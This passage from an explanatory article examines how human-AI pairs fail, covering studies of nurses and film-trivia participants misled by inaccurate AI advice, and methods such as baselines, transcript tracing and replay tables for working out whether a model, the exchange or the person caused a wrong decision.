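If feedback caused this difference, explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. But the row with feedback is based on only 24 results, and no experiment randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies may have differed in other ways. Feedback is also slow or missing in many jobs. A radiologist may never learn what happened to a patient, and a recruiter doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have performed. Experiments without feedback may be more realistic for those jobs.

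Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update, which covers generative AI, found a similar shortfall when comparing human-AI pairs with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Pairs did better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task than when both did all of it. Their 2024 analysis could hardly test this because only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. In the update, AI explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they present these associations as ideas to test in experiments.

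Only 54 of the update's 451 experiments measured how the AI performed alone, which is the comparison needed to reveal a failure. The others can show that AI helped people, but not whether those people discarded much of what the AI offered.

A pair that beats both baselines on one set of questions may not beat them on another. Riedl and Weidmann re-analysed Gagan Bansal's experiment, treating its questions as a sample from a larger pool. The pairs' advantage held up for judging whether reviews were positive or negative, but their advantage on the law-school questions might have disappeared with different questions of the same kind.

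### Which method finds which failure

It is hard to tell from a total score why a collaboration failed, and some failures don't affect the score until much later. Each method below detects something the others can miss.

| Method | Failure it can reveal | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the pair with the person alone and the AI alone | The pair does worse than one of them would | Where the loss happened |
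| Split results by whether the AI was right and how confident it was | People reject good advice or accept bad advice | Why they did so |
| Trace the transcript | Facts never reached the AI, or a right answer never reached the decision | What people thought but didn't type |
| Test people without the AI | They lost a skill or never gained it | Whether they lack skill or effort |
| Ask a colleague to reconstruct the decision from its record | The record omits the reasons | Whether the decision was right |

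A fair AI-alone baseline needs prompts that suit the comparison. Researchers can use a score from a carefully written prompt, like GPT-4's 92% in Goh's trial, to estimate how much people could gain by asking better questions. To estimate how much a better model could help people as they work now, they would need a score from the prompts that users actually write.

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right can reveal that an apparent improvement is only greater compliance with the AI, as it did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Splitting them by the AI's confidence also helps. In the chest X-ray study, this showed that predictions made with middling confidence caused the harm. Confidence can be least useful when the person and the AI disagree, which is when it matters most. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, choosing the more confident answer in disagreements worked little better than chance.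 An overall measure of how well an AI's confidence matches its accuracy could miss this because it includes the easy cases on which everyone agrees.

Model error is harder to separate from collaboration failure in a conversation, because the AI doesn't give everyone the same answer. Riedl and Weidmann therefore measured how often the AI could solve each question alone. People who chatted with an AI improved even on questions it couldn't solve, so they weren't just copying its answers.

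Transcripts show where a conversation failed, as they did in Bean's trial. If the AI could have given the right answer but never did, the AI may not have had all the facts. If it did give the right answer, the person had trouble using it. A transcript can't show why someone ignored a suggestion, so researchers also need interviews or a few questions at the end.

A test without the AI needs a comparison group and a record of how long people spend on each problem. A student who skips a fraction problem after ten seconds and one who works on it for five minutes and gets it wrong both score zero, but only the second has clearly shown a lack of skill. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts.

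None of the scribe trials checked whether a colleague could reconstruct a decision from the note, but this would be simple to check. Researchers could ask a doctor on the day what they had considered and why they ruled it out, then give the note to a second doctor and ask the same questions. A harder version would change one fact and ask whether the decision still holds. In the example of the woman with the sore calf, researchers would tell the second doctor that she had stopped taking her blood thinner. If the second doctor didn't think of a clot, the note didn't convey enough of the first doctor's reasoning. A programming team could similarly ask someone new whether a proposed change to the code is safe. Researchers would need to run the same check on notes or code that people wrote themselves, since those omit reasons too.

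### Varying the AI's accuracy on purpose

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is to find out how people respond to its errors. If it is right 99% of the time, 1,000 decisions contain only about ten errors. Researchers can collect more by choosing cases that the AI gets wrong.

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on patient cases, deliberately including some where an AI's prediction was good, some where it was mediocre and some where it was poor. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant reviewed ten patients and rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were that each patient would need emergency care. They worked with no AI, with the AI's percentage prediction, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both the prediction and the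 notes.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than when working alone if the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse if they were most misleading. The percentages measure how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients. A drop of 100% would mean that participants no longer told the two groups apart, and a larger drop means that they worried more about the patients who were not in danger.

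An average could easily hide the losses when the AI misleads. With a gain of 60% when the AI is right and a loss of 110% when it is misleading, the average would still be a gain of 43% if it misled in one case in ten (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110). A hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the tool, but whether it should depends on how much harm the misled cases do, which the average doesn't include.

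The worst results count as model error if the test is whether correct outputs would have prevented the harm. But participants had found some of those cases easy when working alone, so the misleading predictions kept them from using an ability they already had. Showing the highlighted data alongside the prediction made little difference, even when the data contradicted it. Morey and colleagues conclude that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, which Guo would call a discrimination loss. Nearly all the participants were students, so experienced nurses might recover better.

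In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. People could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. Across the conditions where nothing was at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. One of the experiments measured confidence, which averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it. Some people with AI must have dropped answers they knew or could have worked out.

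Financial incentives helped a little. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In one of these, the incentive reduced the average number of questions on which people asked the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%. They still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who had the same incentive but no AI. From these figures, the average loss over the six questions works out to about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it.

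Marcoccia and colleagues used wrong advice because following good advice is usually sensible, even for someone who has stopped thinking, so it is hard to tell who has. They argue that deferring to an AI that is nearly always wrong can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But people decide whether to defer based on how reliable they expect the AI to be, and it isn't foolish to expect a chatbot to know about films. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments show that having an AI's answer available can lead people to give an answer when they would otherwise say "I don't know", and the effect of the incentives suggests that some people weren't trying very hard. Neither result shows that deferring was a poor strategy given what people knew.

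The experiments also can't show what happens when the AI is usually right, as Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge. With accurate advice, fewer "I don't know" responses would often be an improvement, because people would be giving correct answers instead. Here, accuracy fell because the model was wrong and people accepted its answers.

The nursing study includes both good and bad advice, so it lets us weigh gains against losses. The film experiments include only bad advice but examine one response to it in more detail. Neither isolates failures that happen when every output is correct. Isolating those failures requires a condition like Dell'Acqua's perfect AI, where AI error can't be the cause of a wrong decision.

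### Blaming the wrong cause

In the 100-case example, the pair gave 20 wrong final answers. The AI had been wrong in nine of those cases and right in the other 11. It made 15 errors in total, but the person caught six. An investigator who knows only the AI's 15% error rate might blame it for 15 of the wrong final answers, while one who notices instead that the pair did worse than the AI alone might blame the person for all 20 and overlook the nine that began with an AI error.

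Either mistake leads to the wrong remedy. Suppose the hospital or company replaces the AI with one that is always right, and the person still accepts 56% of the answers that differ from their own. The person would keep the 70 answers they already had right and accept the AI's answer in about 17 of the other 30 cases. That leaves 13 cases wrong, so the perfect AI would remove only seven of the 20 errors. Accepting every correct answer from the original AI would remove 11. People may trust a better AI more, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, in which case the perfect AI would remove a few more than seven.

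In practice, investigators often have even less information. For example, a pharmacist might ask an AI for the usual adult dose of a drug without mentioning that the patient has kidney failure. The AI correctly gives the usual dose, which is too high for this patient. If the incident report records only that the AI suggested an excessive dose, the error looks like a hallucination, and the hospital may look for a more accurate model. In another case, the AI might invent a dose that the pharmacist then enters. If the report mentions only the pharmacist's entry, the error looks like carelessness, and the hospital may retrain the pharmacist while the model continues to invent doses.

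To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the question the pharmacist typed and the AI's reply. Asking the AI again with the full facts also helps.

| AI's reply to the question as typed | AI's reply with the full facts | Likely cause of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and it fits the case | Right | The person rejected or misread it |
| Right, but for a different case | Right | The exchange: a fact never reached the AI |
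| Wrong | Right | The exchange and the model together |
| Wrong | Wrong | Model error that the person didn't catch |

Knowing the cause of a failure doesn't settle whether the user or the AI should change. The pharmacist could have mentioned the kidney failure, but the AI could also have asked about it. The versions of SymptomAI that interviewed their users would have been more likely to ask. Some failures have two causes, as when a doctor's misleading reasoning leads a model to the wrong diagnosis.

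Even a clear hallucination doesn't show how the person responded to it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. A person may make the same wrong decision because they believed a false answer completely, doubted it but had no time to check, or checked it against a source that was also wrong. A warning about the AI's errors might help someone who believed the answer, but someone who had no time needs a quicker way to check.

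A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one right answer when the investigator asks again doesn't prove that the original question caused the error. The investigator should ask several times with the missing fact and several times without it, then compare how often the model is right. They also need to know which version of the model the person used, because a newer version may correctly answer a question that the earlier one got wrong.
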